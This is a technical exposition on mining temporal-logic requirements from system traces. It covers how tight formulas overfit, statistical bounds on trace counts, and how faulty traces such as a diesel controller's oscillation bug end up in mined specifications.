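In words, the car cannot reach 100 mph within τ seconds while keeping the engine below π rpm. Fast acceleration needs high engine speeds, so a car that has to keep its engine speed down takes longer. The two versions of the paper report these results:

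| Parameter with priority | Time | Engine speed (2013) | Engine speed (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12.20 s | 4997 rpm | 4997 rpm |
| Engine speed | about 49.9 s | 3278.3 or 3273 rpm | 3682 rpm |

With time first, the formula describes how quickly the car can get to 100 mph. With engine speed first, it describes how gently the engine can run if the driver has nearly 50 seconds to reach that speed. An engineer working on a sports car would probably want the first formula, and one trying to reduce engine noise would probably want the second. Nobody set either number as a target for the car.

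For the engine speed in the second row, the results table of the 2015 paper has 3682 rpm, but its text has 3278 rpm, as do both the text and the table of the 2013 paper. The lower figure is more plausible. With the tolerance of 5 rpm that Jin and colleagues used, a tight value of 3278 means they had found a run that reached 100 mph in about 50 seconds with the engine below roughly 3283 rpm. That run also stays below 3682 rpm, so if the model and the permitted inputs were the same, it refutes the formula in the 2015 table. A misprint or a change to the model could also explain the difference.

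The other number in each pair may not describe the car. The engine never exceeds 4857 rpm, so a cap of 4997 doesn't restrict it, and the first formula means only that the car cannot reach 100 mph in 12.2 seconds at any engine speed. The 4997 rpm and 49.9 seconds are probably the ends of search ranges that the researchers set at 5000 rpm and 50 seconds. Someone who found "12.20 s, 4997 rpm" in a specification could easily take both for properties of the car.

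Jin and colleagues found a smaller trade-off in a petrol engine controller that keeps the air-to-fuel ratio close to a reference value. They disturbed it with throttle pulses and mined how long the ratio took to settle and how wide a band it settled into. When they tightened the band first, the ratio settled to within 0.005 of the reference in 1.405 seconds. When they tightened the time first, it settled in 1.244 seconds, but to within 0.0075. Widening the band by half therefore shortens the settling time by 0.16 seconds. Jin and colleagues consider both results valuable, the first as a measure of how closely the controller tracks its reference and the second as a measure of how fast it responds. An engineer writing a requirement, however, has to choose one of them or something in between. A band of 0.006, for example, would have a settling time from 1.244 to 1.405 seconds.

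Hoxha and colleagues have the engineer make this choice explicitly. They treat the tight combinations as a Pareto front, where tightening one parameter means loosening another. The engineer supplies a priority function, such as a weighted sum of the parameters, and the search returns the point on the front that is best under that function. Repeating the search with random weights maps out much of the front, so the engineer can see how much engine speed must be traded for a faster time before deciding. Choosing a point on this front, which is derived from the system's behaviour, expresses what the engineer wants.

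### No room to spare

A tight formula has almost no robustness on the traces it came from. For a single limit, the margin is less than δ by definition. This is a problem when engineers use the formula to test the next version of a system, which is one of the main uses Jin and colleagues propose.

Suppose the car in the five readings has an intended limit of 120 mph and the miner has returned 112. The simulation is then rerun with a finer time step, and the speed peaks at 112.6 mph. This run fails the mined formula even though it is 7.4 mph below the intended limit. For the gearbox, the mined limit is looser than the intended one, so a new version that reached 150 mph would pass the mined test while exceeding the intended limit by 30 mph.

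Adding a margin would loosen the mined limit, but the traces don't determine how large the margin should be. Adding 5% to 112 gives 117.6 mph, which is safe if the intended limit is 120 and too lenient if it is 115. If repeated runs vary, a statistician could estimate how far the next peak is likely to exceed 112. A margin of that size would prevent many false alarms, but it would reflect random variation rather than what the designer would tolerate. In the diesel engine study, the 10% tolerance for error came from the control designer.

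The lack of margin is useful when engineers rewrite a controller's code and want its behaviour to stay exactly the same, because they will want to look at any change in the peak speed. Even then, the test detects only increases. If the rewrite accidentally cut the car's top speed to 90 mph, "always at most 112 mph" would still be true.

### Learning from positive examples only

The mining loop can at least run new simulations to look for a higher peak. In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues consider a harder case, where the engineer has a template and a fixed set of recordings but no simulator and no failed runs. They give the example of self-driving cars on real roads, where nobody can safely provoke violations.

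The recordings are positive examples only in the sense that the system produced them, since the missing negative examples are trajectories "that the system will never execute". The label doesn't imply that anyone approved the recorded behavior. Inferring that $b$ is at least $m$ therefore also requires assuming that the designer would have accepted what the system did.

TeLEx replaces robustness with a score that is highest just inside the limit. For a single inequality with robustness $r$, the score is

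$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r + e^{-\beta r}} - e^{-r},$$

where the user chooses β, which must be at least 1. With β = 10 it takes these values:

| Robustness $r$ | −0.1 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | 8 | 388 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $P(r)$ | −0.72 | 0 | 2.24 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.003 |

A violated limit has a negative score, and a very loose one has a score close to zero. Jha and colleagues considered bringing the robustness as close to zero as possible. They rejected this because a slightly violated limit would look almost as good as one that is just satisfied, and because the sharp corner at zero hampers gradient-based optimizers. With their smooth score, a gradient-based optimizer ran 30 to 100 times faster than a gradient-free one.

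This scoring leaves a little slack, but the amount doesn't depend on what anyone would accept. The score peaks at a robustness of 0.24 with β = 10 and about 0.15 with β = 20, in the signal's units. For "always", TeLEx uses the lowest score over the interval, which can leave far less slack. On the five speed readings with β = 10, the best limit would be about 112.0009 mph. The reading of 0 mph is so far from this limit that it scores below 0.01, and raising the limit only lowers that score. A second setting, γ, trades tightness in time against tightness in signal values, much like the parameter order in Jin and colleagues' routine. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that several answers can be equally tight and would like to let users specify which parameters to tighten.

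In one experiment, Jha and colleagues simulated two guards who patrol a grid, each moving towards the nearest intruder. Using TeLEx, they found that the guards always stay at least 4.998 units apart, which they describe as an emergent property of the movement rule. A designer who cared only about collisions would have accepted any distance above zero, and nothing in the simulation suggests that anyone wanted a separation of about 5.

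Jha and colleagues also mined 221 seconds of public driving data from a car on a main road near San Francisco. They found that whenever the steering angle was beyond 0.2 in either direction, the speed was at most 22.01, in the units of the recording, with a robustness of 0.004. They say that this property captures the "required slowing down" in a turn, but the recording shows only how much this driver slowed down. They suggest extracting such relations from good manual driving and enforcing them on autonomous cars. If the driver was good, the right limit for such turns is at least about 22. But a system that enforced 22.01 would also forbid 22.1, although nobody had judged that speed too fast.

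Jha and colleagues point to older theory on learning from positive examples. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no method can identify every regular language, a simple type of string set, from positive examples alone. A learner that sees only valid strings cannot rule out a larger language that contains them all, just as a miner cannot rule out a higher limit. Two years later, James Horning obtained a more hopeful result for grammars, provided the examples are drawn at random from the target grammar. For a speed limit, this would mean sampling from all the driving the designer would accept. The recordings sample only what one driver did, and if that driver never takes a bend at 25, they don't show whether the designer would have accepted 25.

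## Overfitting to a limited set of traces

A tight formula exactly fits the traces it was mined from, but engineers want it to hold for all of the system's runs, including unrecorded ones. A formula mined from few traces is usually too strict to do this, regardless of what the designer intended.

### Each trace removes values

Take the template "speed always at most π" again. A trace that peaks at 112 mph leaves every limit from 112 upwards possible. A second trace that peaks at 104 changes nothing, and a third that peaks at 117 rules out the limits below 117. No later trace can bring a rejected limit back, because the formula has to be true of every trace collected. If $V(x)$ is the set of parameter values for which trace $x$ satisfies the template, the values that fit all $N$ traces are

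$$V(x_1)\cap V(x_2)\cap\dots\cap V(x_N),$$

and a further trace either leaves this set unchanged or shrinks it.

For a template with one parameter, the miner returns the strictest value that holds on every trace in the set, so adding traces can only loosen the formula. If the parameter is an upper bound on a signal, for example, the miner sets it to the highest peak in the traces. That peak is never above the highest the system can produce, and with few traces it is normally below it. A formula mined from few traces is therefore normally too strict for the system.

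With two parameters, adding a trace still shrinks the set, but one of the returned numbers can become stricter. Suppose a miner finds the time from which a pressure stays within some band around its target. It allows bands of up to 10 units and tightens the time first, then the band. On the pressure trace used earlier for settling time, it returns 3 seconds and 9 units. A second trace is 12 units off target at 3 seconds and at most 5 units off after that. Adding it raises the time to 4 seconds. The first trace is at most 6 units off from then on, so the band narrows to 6. An engineer who compared only the bands would think the controller had improved.

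### The shortest stay in second gear

Jin and colleagues ran their miner three times on the dwell-time template for the gearbox, which requires the car to stay in second gear for at least τ seconds after shifting into it. A longer minimum is stricter here, so the tightest value is the shortest stay on record. Between runs they changed the number of random starting points for the falsifier's search:

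| Starting points | Simulations | Rounds of mining | Mined minimum stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 5 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 7 | 0.1367 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 8 | 0.0586 s |

The first formula requires a stay about 18 times as long as the third. An engineer who had stopped after 77 simulations would have had no warning, because that run, like the others, ended with the falsifier finding no counterexample. The requirement "at least one second in second gear" also sounds like something a designer might have asked for.

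The falsifier missed the short stays because its search depends on gradual changes in robustness. From each starting point, it makes small changes to the input and keeps those that lower the robustness. This works for a speed limit, because slightly more throttle gives a slightly higher peak speed and slightly lower robustness. The dwell-time formula tests whether the gear equals 2, and the robustness of that test takes only whole-number values, such as 0 in second gear and −1 in first. If the current formula requires a stay of at least 1.05 seconds, a run with a stay of 1.4 seconds can have the same robustness as one with a stay of 1.1 seconds. The search then does not favor the shorter stay, although it is much closer to a violation.

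Jin and colleagues call such a robustness function "flat" and report that with few starting points, the local searches got stuck on it. More starting points helped because the random sampling covered the inputs more densely, and some points landed near inputs that produced a short stay. The mined value might have kept falling with more than 1,000 starting points, since going from 100 to 1,000 still cut it by more than half and nobody reports a result for 10,000. Mined values should be trusted less when the formula tests gears, switches or other discrete signals.

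### What an unsuccessful search proves

The last dwell-time run produced a trace in which the simulated gearbox leaves second gear after about 0.06 seconds, but it didn't rule out shorter stays.

The falsifier searches for the lowest robustness that any permitted input can produce. If that minimum is not negative, the pseudocode in the 2015 paper reports that the system satisfies the formula. In practice, the search returns only the lowest value it reached, which may not be the true minimum. The first two dwell-time runs each ended with a formula that the model did not satisfy.

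An unsuccessful search for a counterexample ends when its budget runs out. Jin and colleagues stopped after 1,000 simulations without a counterexample for the petrol engine controller, and after 2,000 for a revised version of the diesel controller. Mining the settling time of that diesel controller took 100,828 simulations over 18 rounds. A long unsuccessful search is better evidence than a short one, though how much better varies with the template. Verification tools that compute an outer bound on everything a system can do could prove that no counterexample exists. Jin and colleagues suggest them as a final step, but in their experience these tools did not scale to models as complex as theirs.

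### How many traces are enough

If the traces are a random sample, we can calculate the risk that the next one breaks the formula. We assume that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, which holds for independent runs under the same conditions. We also assume that peak speeds vary continuously, so that no two runs have the same peak speed.

The miner sees $N$ runs and returns the highest peak. The next run breaks that limit only if it has the highest peak of all $N+1$ runs. Each run is equally likely to be the highest, so

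$$P(\text{next run breaks the limit}) = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With 99 traces, the risk is 1%. It is lower if ties can occur, for instance because an electronic limiter holds many runs at 120 mph.

A formula with $d$ such limits on different signals fails if the next run sets a new record in any of them. Each record has probability $1/(N+1)$, so the formula fails with probability at most $d/(N+1)$. For the gearbox formula, which has two limits, this is at most 2% after 99 random traces. The actual probability would probably be closer to 1%, because full throttle produces both the highest vehicle speed and the highest engine speed.

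The same bound covers some templates whose parameters interact. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) defines the support set of a solution fitted to random samples as the samples whose removal would change that solution. If the next trace violates the mined formula, adding it changes the result, so it must belong to the support set of all $N+1$ traces. Jin and colleagues' fitting routine tightens one parameter at a time. For a monotonic template, one trace is enough to stop each step, so the support set has at most $d$ traces and the bound is again $d/(N+1)$. The engineer has to fix the order of the parameters before looking at the traces.

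These figures are averages over all the samples that an engineer might have collected, and an unlucky sample may contain no fast runs. Let $q$ be the speed that exactly 1% of future runs would exceed. The mined limit falls below $q$ only if all $N$ recorded peaks do, which has probability $0.99^N$ if the runs are independent. With 99 traces, there is a 37% chance that more than 1% of future runs will break the limit. With 299 traces, the chance drops to 4.95%, which gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of future runs will violate a single mined limit.

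| Independent traces | Average risk that the next one breaks the limit | Violation rate that 95% confidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Formulas with several limits need more traces. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) relies on a standard theorem for choosing the sample size. For $d$ separate limits, the probability that the violation rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

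$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

For one limit, this reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the calculation above. For two limits, an engineer needs 473 traces to meet the same 1% and 95% targets.

### When the calculation fails

A falsifier's traces are not exchangeable. Each counterexample has to violate the formula fitted to the traces before it, so if the formula is a speed limit, each counterexample has a higher peak speed than all the earlier traces. The last of 100 exchangeable runs would have the highest peak only 1% of the time, but the last counterexample always does. The 1,246 simulations in the dwell-time experiment therefore can't serve as $N$. A limit found by a falsifier may well be safer than one from the same number of random runs, because the falsifier searches for extremes, but the formulas above can't be used to calculate how much safer.

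An engineer can check a mined formula for overfitting by testing it on new random traces drawn after the mining is done. If more than 1% of runs violated the formula, the chance that 299 independent runs would all satisfy it would be below 5%. If all 299 do satisfy it, the engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs violate the formula, however the miner found it. If a run fails and the engineer refits the formula, testing the new version takes another 299 new runs.

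Random sampling also requires a specified distribution. Jin and colleagues' falsifier draws its starting points uniformly from the permitted input settings. 299 simulations drawn that way would support a claim about uniformly drawn throttle settings, but people don't drive that way. Recordings of real driving are more relevant, but 299 short pieces of one commute are not independent, because they share a driver, a road and a day.

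Systems are often used in different conditions from those in which their traces were recorded. Wang and colleagues study training traces from calmer conditions, and correct for the difference by weighting each trace by how common such a trace is in use divided by how common it is in the training data. With exact weights, they can restore a statistical guarantee, provided that the labelling rule stays the same and that every kind of trace that occurs in use could also have occurred in training. In practice they estimate the weights from nearby traces and cap extreme values, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

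Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data. Wang and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Suppose 10 of 100 traces come from rough conditions and have a weight of 9.1 each, while the other 90 have a weight of 0.1 each. The effective sample size is then about 12, so an estimate from these traces is about as unstable as one from 12 equally weighted traces.

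None of these calculations uses the designer's intended limit. If 299 random runs of the gearbox all stayed at or below 155.5 mph, an engineer could be fairly confident that 99% of similar runs would too, although the designer wanted a limit of 120 mph.

### Formulas that memorize their labels

Miners that work without a template can overfit in another way, because they choose the shape of the formula as well as its numbers. Neider and Roy show that without a limit on size, the problem becomes trivial. Take any good trace $u$ and any bad trace $v$. They differ somewhere, so a formula about the first moment at which they differ can be true of $u$ and false of $v$. Call it $\varphi_{u,v}$. The formula

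$$\bigvee_{u}\;\bigwedge_{v}\;\varphi_{u,v}$$

is then true of every good trace and false of every bad one. (The survey prints the "and" and the "or" the other way round, which does not work in general.) In words, the formula requires a trace to differ from every bad example in the way that one of the good examples does.

For the delivery robot described earlier, a formula of this kind might be "the smallest gap is 0.9 m, or 0.7 m, or 1.2 m". It classifies all six braking tests correctly but rejects a new safe run with a gap of 1.0 m. Neider and Roy say that such a formula only lists the differences between the examples and does not capture the pattern.

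The usual remedy is to look for the smallest formula that separates the groups, which is how *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) defines the learning problem. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) also sets a maximum size, both to prevent overfitting and to guarantee that the search ends. Saveri and Bortolussi fill their database with formulas of at most 5 nodes (operators and inequalities) and take the thresholds from 10 values between −4 and 4. They prefer small formulas because people understand them more easily, but the restriction also limits how closely a formula can fit the particular traces.

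A formula's size depends partly on convention. Neider and Roy count a repeated part of a formula once, while Bathie and colleagues count it each time it appears. The survey's example $(p\,\mathcal{U}\,\Box q)\vee X(\Box q)$, where $X$ means "at the next step", therefore has size 6 under the first convention and 8 under the second.

Limiting the size of formulas helps because it limits how many the miner can choose from. Call a formula bad if it misclassifies more than 1% of future traces. The chance that a particular bad formula fits $N$ independent labelled traces perfectly is below $0.99^N$. If the miner can choose among $H$ formulas, the chance that any bad one fits is below $H\times 0.99^N$. For a million formulas, $N$ has to be at least 1,673 to bring this bound below 5%, compared with 299 for a formula fixed in advance. A billion formulas would need 2,361 traces. The number of traces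 needed grows slowly with $H$, but each extra operator multiplies $H$, and without a size limit $H$ is infinite.

Faster tools make the limit on formula size more important. Bathie and colleagues' tool tries all formulas up to a modest size, then builds much larger ones by joining these with "and" and "or", the same connectives used in the memorizing formula. The tool is still designed to find small formulas, and in 98% of the benchmark tasks its formulas were no larger than those of existing tools.

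### Held-out tests

The standard check for memorizing is to withhold some labelled traces from the miner and see how well the formula classifies them. A formula that merely listed its training examples would do badly, so a good score means the miner has found a pattern that extends beyond the training traces, at least to traces collected in the same way. The engineer also has to choose the formula without using the test traces, because mining 50 formulas and keeping the one with the best test score amounts to training on those traces.

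Good held-out accuracy doesn't identify a single formula. The paper by Wang and colleagues on changed conditions lists formulas that different methods learned from recordings of ships:

| Method | Condition on $x$ | Condition on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| TLINet, a neural network that learns STL formulas | below 25.89 at some point in steps 55–60 | above 23.77 throughout steps 0–16 |
| Boosted decision trees | below 30.85 at some point in steps 28–53, and above 11.10 | above 21.31 throughout steps 2–26 |

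Both formulas misclassify roughly 1% of the recordings, if the 1.25 that the paper gives for TLINet is a percentage. But a ship that reached $x = 28$ at step 40 and then stopped would satisfy the second formula's condition on $x$ and violate the first's. Either formula is adequate for sorting these recordings, but a harbour authority that wanted to tell captains where to be and when would get contradictory instructions from the two.

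Accurate formulas can also leave out part of the task. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* describes a simulated robot arm that has to put block A and then block B into a basket without crossing a barrier. A run counts as a failure if a block misses the basket, if the arm breaks the constraint or if it places the blocks in the wrong order. The researchers collected 2,000 runs, trained on 60% of them and tested on 20%. The learned formula was

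$$\Box_{[24,38]}\big(112.10 < x_1 < 146.98 \;\wedge\; 63.74 < y_1 < 88.83\big),$$

where $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the position of block A. It misclassified 2.2% of the test runs and doesn't mention block B.

The paper concludes that the behaviour of block A is enough for accurate classification and calls the formula a "simplified yet sufficient specification". The formula is sufficient for sorting runs like these, where the position of A apparently nearly always indicated whether the whole task had succeeded. As a requirement, it would accept a robot that put A in the basket and dropped B on the floor. The test runs came from the same collection as the training runs and contained the same regularity, so testing on them could not reveal that the formula leaves out B. The temperature formula for the delivery robot could pass a held-out test for the same reason, if the new unsafe runs also took place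 in the cold.

### A guarantee for the label

Since 2025, several papers have used conformal prediction, a method for turning a classifier's scores into predictions with a guaranteed success rate. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to traces that each belong to one of several classes. They learn one formula per class, which traces of that class should satisfy and all other traces should violate. A trace's score for a class measures how far its robustness values are from that pattern, with zero for a perfect match.

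They then compute the scores of a separate set of calibration traces whose classes they know. For a class with $n$ calibration traces and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For a new trace, the method returns every class whose score is within its threshold. If the new trace is exchangeable with the calibration traces of its class, the returned set contains the true class with probability at least $1-\alpha$ because, as before, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. With 99 calibration traces and α = 1%, $k$ is 99, so the threshold is the largest calibration score and the error rate is 1/(N+1), the same as for a tight speed limit.

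One of their datasets has 2,000 ship trajectories in three classes. They used 1,200 for training, 300 for choosing a model, 249 for calibration and 251 for testing. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the returned set should contain the true class 90% of the time. Coverage for one class was only 79.4% when all classes shared a threshold, but all three classes reached about 92% when each had its own.

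A reader could easily take this for a 90% guarantee that the formulas are right. Wang and colleagues state that it concerns whether the set includes the true label, and not whether the trace satisfies the formula. They therefore also measured how many test traces satisfied the formula for their own class:

| Ship data | Classified correctly | Satisfy their class's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before tightening | 98.0% | 92.4% |
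| After tightening | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| After tightening, with a weaker penalty for violations | 97.6% | 75.7% |

Tightening the formulas with the TeLEx score made them false for more of the traces they were supposed to describe. In the last row, almost a quarter of the ships violate their own class's formula, yet accuracy is higher than in the row above. This is possible because the classifier picks the class whose formula the trace misses by the least. In a dataset of robot-arm movements, the learned formula for a rotating task set a height limit slightly outside the recorded range. No test trace of that task satisfied the formula, but the classifier still labeled 71% of those traces correctly.

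Wang and colleagues' third dataset comes closest to testing whether mining recovers a requirement, because the requirements were known in advance. A program generated 17,500 trajectories in seven classes, each from a list of regions to be in at certain times. The mined formulas classified 99.5% of the test trajectories correctly, but they report that the formulas keep the conditions needed to tell the classes apart, not the full requirements behind the data. For one class, the entire formula is that $x$ stays above 3.5 from step 17 to step 19, which leaves the rest of the trajectory unconstrained.

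## How existing bugs become requirements

Mined formulas can leave out conditions the designer wanted, as the trajectory formulas did. They can also permit behaviour the designer would have called a fault. If one of the traces is faulty, a miner that has to fit every trace loosens the formula until that trace satisfies it.

### How a fault gets into the formula

Suppose the pressure controller from the settling-time example has a bug, and the pressure keeps swinging around its target instead of settling. The table shows the pressure minus the target for the working controller, as before, and for an invented faulty one:

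| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | −100 | −30 | 18 | 9 | −6 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty | −100 | −30 | 18 | 12 | −13 | 12 | −12 | 13 | −12 |

The engineer mines the template "from time τ onwards the pressure stays within π units of its target", allowing π to be at most 15 and minimizing τ before π. The working controller gives τ = 3 seconds and π = 9 units, and the faulty one gives τ = 3 seconds and π = 13 units. The second result looks like an ordinary settling requirement with a slightly generous band, although the faulty controller's pressure never settles.

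Adding traces of the working controller doesn't help, since extra traces never restore a value that the faulty trace has ruled out.

Collecting more traces can make a mined requirement more likely to allow a bug. If a fault appears in 1% of independent runs, the 299 traces that gave good protection against overfitting have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run, which can then set the mined limit. A falsifier raises that chance further, because faulty runs are often among the extremes it searches for.

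When a miner chooses the whole formula, not just its numbers, a faulty trace can remove a requirement altogether. Zhang and colleagues planted a defect in their example of two processes sharing a resource that can leave both waiting for each other forever. The analyst marks a trace of this deadlock as negative, adds a constraint on the order of the steps, and gets the formula "whenever the first process is waiting, it eventually enters its critical section". If the analyst had left the trace among the normal runs, the miner could not have returned this formula, because the trace violates it. The formula "the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time" would still have fit the traces, since processes that wait forever never violate it.

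### The diesel engine controller

Jin and colleagues found a real fault when they mined requirements for an experimental controller that regulates the air supply to a diesel engine. The controller's model had more than 4,000 blocks, including lookup tables, switches and custom functions. The output was the pressure in the intake manifold, the pipework that feeds air to the cylinders. They kept the mined values secret for commercial reasons and published only how the study proceeded.

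The overshoot limit was mined first. The falsifier refuted seven candidate formulas and failed to refute the eighth, after 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. The paper reports nothing odd about the result. An overshoot limit depends only on the highest peak, so a later oscillation that stays below that peak does not affect it.

Next they mined the settling time with the template

$$\Box_{[\tau,\infty)}(|x| < \pi),$$

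where $x$ is the difference between the pressure and its reference value. They tightened the time before the error, as the designers preferred. After four rounds the procedure stopped, because the mined settling time was very close to the end of the simulation and the error was still larger than the 10% that the designers tolerated.

The fitting routine explains this odd result, because it holds the error band at the loosest value in its range while it tightens the time. A settling time near the end of the run therefore means that the pressure was still leaving even the loosest band late in the simulation. Control engineers call such persistent oscillation "hunting". Jin and colleagues had not expected it. When they discussed it with the designers, it turned out to be a real bug, which they traced to a wrong value in a lookup table. Controllers use these tables to store precomputed values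 of the control law, which saves computing time while the engine runs.

The template helped by assuming that the pressure settles at some point. The engineers' plot of the faulty trace has a red line at the maximum error threshold "that we expected to mine", and the pressure swings well outside it. The engineers recognized a fault because they could compare the miner's trace and two numbers with this threshold and the designers' tolerance.

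The settling time came out as late as the end of the simulation because the range for the error band stopped short of the oscillation. In the invented example, a range of up to 10 units would have had the same effect, because no settling time fits the faulty trace. An engineer might be suspicious of such a result, but with a range of up to 15 units, the same trace gives the harmless-looking "3 seconds, 13 units". Whoever chose the range therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, whether the bug would stand out.

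In the 2013 version of the study, Jin and colleagues mention other suspicious behaviour, some of it "Zeno-like", meaning that the model switches modes faster and faster, without limit, in a finite time. They suspected either an error in the model or a badly tuned numerical solver. If the solver caused this behaviour, a formula mined from those traces would have included behaviour that no real engine shows.

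### If the formula had become the specification

If the engineers had expected no particular threshold and had used the mined formula as the specification, a settling time near the end of the run would have left almost the whole simulation of the real controller unconstrained. A later version could then have oscillated just as badly and passed.

The invented controller shows what happens with a more ordinary-looking formula. Suppose the designer wants the pressure to stay within 5 units of its target from 5 seconds onwards, but the test suite contains the formula mined from the faulty version:

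| Later version | Mined formula (13 units from 3 s) | Intended requirement (5 units from 5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, swings of up to 13 units | passes | fails |
| Swings reduced to 8 units | passes | fails |
| Repaired, as in the working trace | passes | passes |
| Repaired but slower: 14 units off at 3 s, at most 4 off from 5 s | fails | passes |

The only version that fails the mined test is one that works, so a developer who trusts the test might speed up the repaired controller unnecessarily or go back to the old one. The test would still catch a version whose swings grew to 16 units. But if the team mined a new formula from each release, it would lose even that protection, since every increase that reached a release would become the next limit.

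A person had to supply the intended requirement in the last column. Without it, mining would appear to have succeeded in the first two rows of the table.

### Mining the repaired controller

In the real study, the designers fixed the bug and also removed blocks to save computing time, leaving about 3,000. Jin and colleagues then mined both templates again. Mining the overshoot took five rounds, 4,733 simulations and 4.12 hours, or about 3 seconds per simulation compared with almost 7 before. Mining the settling time took 9.15 hours. In the slowest-settling trace they found, the pressure no longer oscillated around its target.

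This is good evidence that the repair worked for the inputs they tried. A wrong value in a part of the table those inputs never reached would have gone undetected both times.

Engineers who simplify a model usually want its behaviour to stay the same, and a formula mined beforehand can help them check that. In this case, the designers repaired the controller at the same time as they simplified it. They could have checked the new version against the old overshoot limit, but not against the old settling-time formula, because they wanted the settling behaviour to change, so someone had to decide which of the old version's properties to keep.

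### Programs that contain errors

Software researchers had faced the same problem a decade earlier. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) mined rules for using an application programming interface (API), the functions through which a program uses a library. Their introductory example is a program that should close a network connection when finished, but under one rare condition returns early and leaves it open.

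Ammons and colleagues looked for the most frequent patterns. Most runs close the connection, so their miner infers that programs should close it. A miner that had to fit every run would drop this rule after a single run that left the connection open. Because the mined rule is stricter than the program it came from, a verification tool can search all paths through the program and find the bug, the path that leaves the connection open.

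*Specification Mining*, a web page about the project, states the principle as "Common behavior is correct behavior". According to the page, the miner guards against learning bugs by working from runs instead of source code, because runs contain fewer errors, and by taking a "vote" among the runs on what is normal.

The principle is an assumption the researchers needed to get started. Ammons and colleagues first state the problem without it. They start with unlabelled traces, some of which may be faulty, and seek an automaton (a diagram of states and permitted steps) that produces exactly the correct ones. They point out that this is impossible because any collection of traces is compatible with any set of correct behaviours. Their final version of the problem assumes a probability distribution that makes correct traces likely and incorrect ones unlikely.

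Researchers tested a specification miner on programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix computers. They hoped it would find a rule about cut and paste. When a program claims ownership of selected text, it must pass along a timestamp from the event that triggered the claim, such as a mouse click. One of the researchers ran each program for a few minutes to record traces. Several programs broke the rule, and the miner failed to find it when trained on traces from all the programs.

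The researchers therefore brought in an expert. They mined a rule from one program's trace, checked the next program against it, and asked the expert to look at every failure. If the expert found nothing wrong, the trace joined the training set and they mined the rule again. Their results for 16 programs were:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Supplied the first trace | 1 |
| Passed the check | 4 |
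| Failed because the mined rule was too narrow | 6 |
| Failed because of a harmless violation | 3 |
| Failed because of a bug | 2 |

The programs with harmless violations used the selection mechanism for a private communication protocol, where the timestamp rule does not apply. Ammons and colleagues concluded that the official manual should state this exception. Their final automaton had six states and closely matched the manual's rule.

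The experiment was useful because it uncovered two bugs and a gap in the documentation. But the expert decided which traces were faulty by consulting the manual, which already contained the rule in English. The experiment shows that mining can formalize a known rule and help find programs that break it. It is weaker evidence that a miner can find the right rule when nobody knows it.

Checking traces by hand is slow, and the group's next project tried to reduce the work. Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues (2003) argue in *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* that correct specifications are as hard to write as correct programs, so people need tools for debugging both. Their tool, Cable, groups similar traces so that a person can judge a whole group at once, but that person still has to know what the programs are supposed to do. On average, debugging a mined specification with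 Cable took less than a third as many decisions as judging every trace, and in one case it took 28 decisions instead of 224.

### Discarding rare behaviour

Voting among runs removes rare behaviour, whether it is correct or faulty, and keeps common faults.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer mines a limit on how hard a car brakes from recordings of 1,000 drives, after discarding the 1% with the hardest braking to guard against errors. Normal braking reaches about 4 m/s². The filter correctly removes three drives in which a broken sensor reported 30 m/s², but it also removes five in which the driver made an emergency stop at 8 m/s². The mined formula then limits braking to about 4 m/s², and a car that obeyed it could not make an emergency stop. No cutoff would remove a software error that delays the brakes by half a second on every drive, because all 1,000 recordings would contain the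 delay.

How often a fault occurs also depends on how people use the system. A wrong value in a lookup table affects every run that reads that entry. If the entry applies to steep hills, the fault would be common in recordings from the Alps and absent from those made in the Netherlands.

Ammons and colleagues compared frequency with an expert's judgement directly. Their program estimates how likely a run is to pass through each part of the automaton and deletes the unlikely parts. An expert who had not seen the program's results did the same by hand for the 27 states of the final automaton:

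| Expert's decision | States | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 9 | above 13% |
| Keep | 3 | 5%, 6% and 9% |
| Delete | 13 | below 6% |
| Delete | 2 | 13% and 20% |

The program and the expert disagreed about five states, or 19%. No frequency cutoff would have reproduced the expert's choices. A cutoff low enough to keep the wanted state at 5% would also keep the two unwanted states at 13% and 20%, and one high enough to delete the unwanted state at 20% would also delete three that the expert wanted. Frequency was still a fairly good guide. But the researchers had already removed the faulty traces, so the comparison mostly tests whether frequency can separate relevant from irrelevant behaviour, which is easier than separating correct behaviour from bugs.

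Other miners tolerate exceptions in a similar way. *Temporal logic specification mining of programs* describes earlier work that keeps a rule about two events if it meets a "satisfaction rate" set by the user. At a rate of 90%, the miner keeps the rule "a program that takes a lock later releases it" if 5% of cases break it. If a common bug raises that share to 15%, the miner drops the rule, even though it is needed more.

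Miners that learn from labelled traces can allow for mistakes in the labels. Neider and Roy describe methods that minimize the proportion of misclassified traces,

$$\frac{\text{good traces that violate the formula}+\text{bad traces that satisfy it}}{\text{all traces}}.$$

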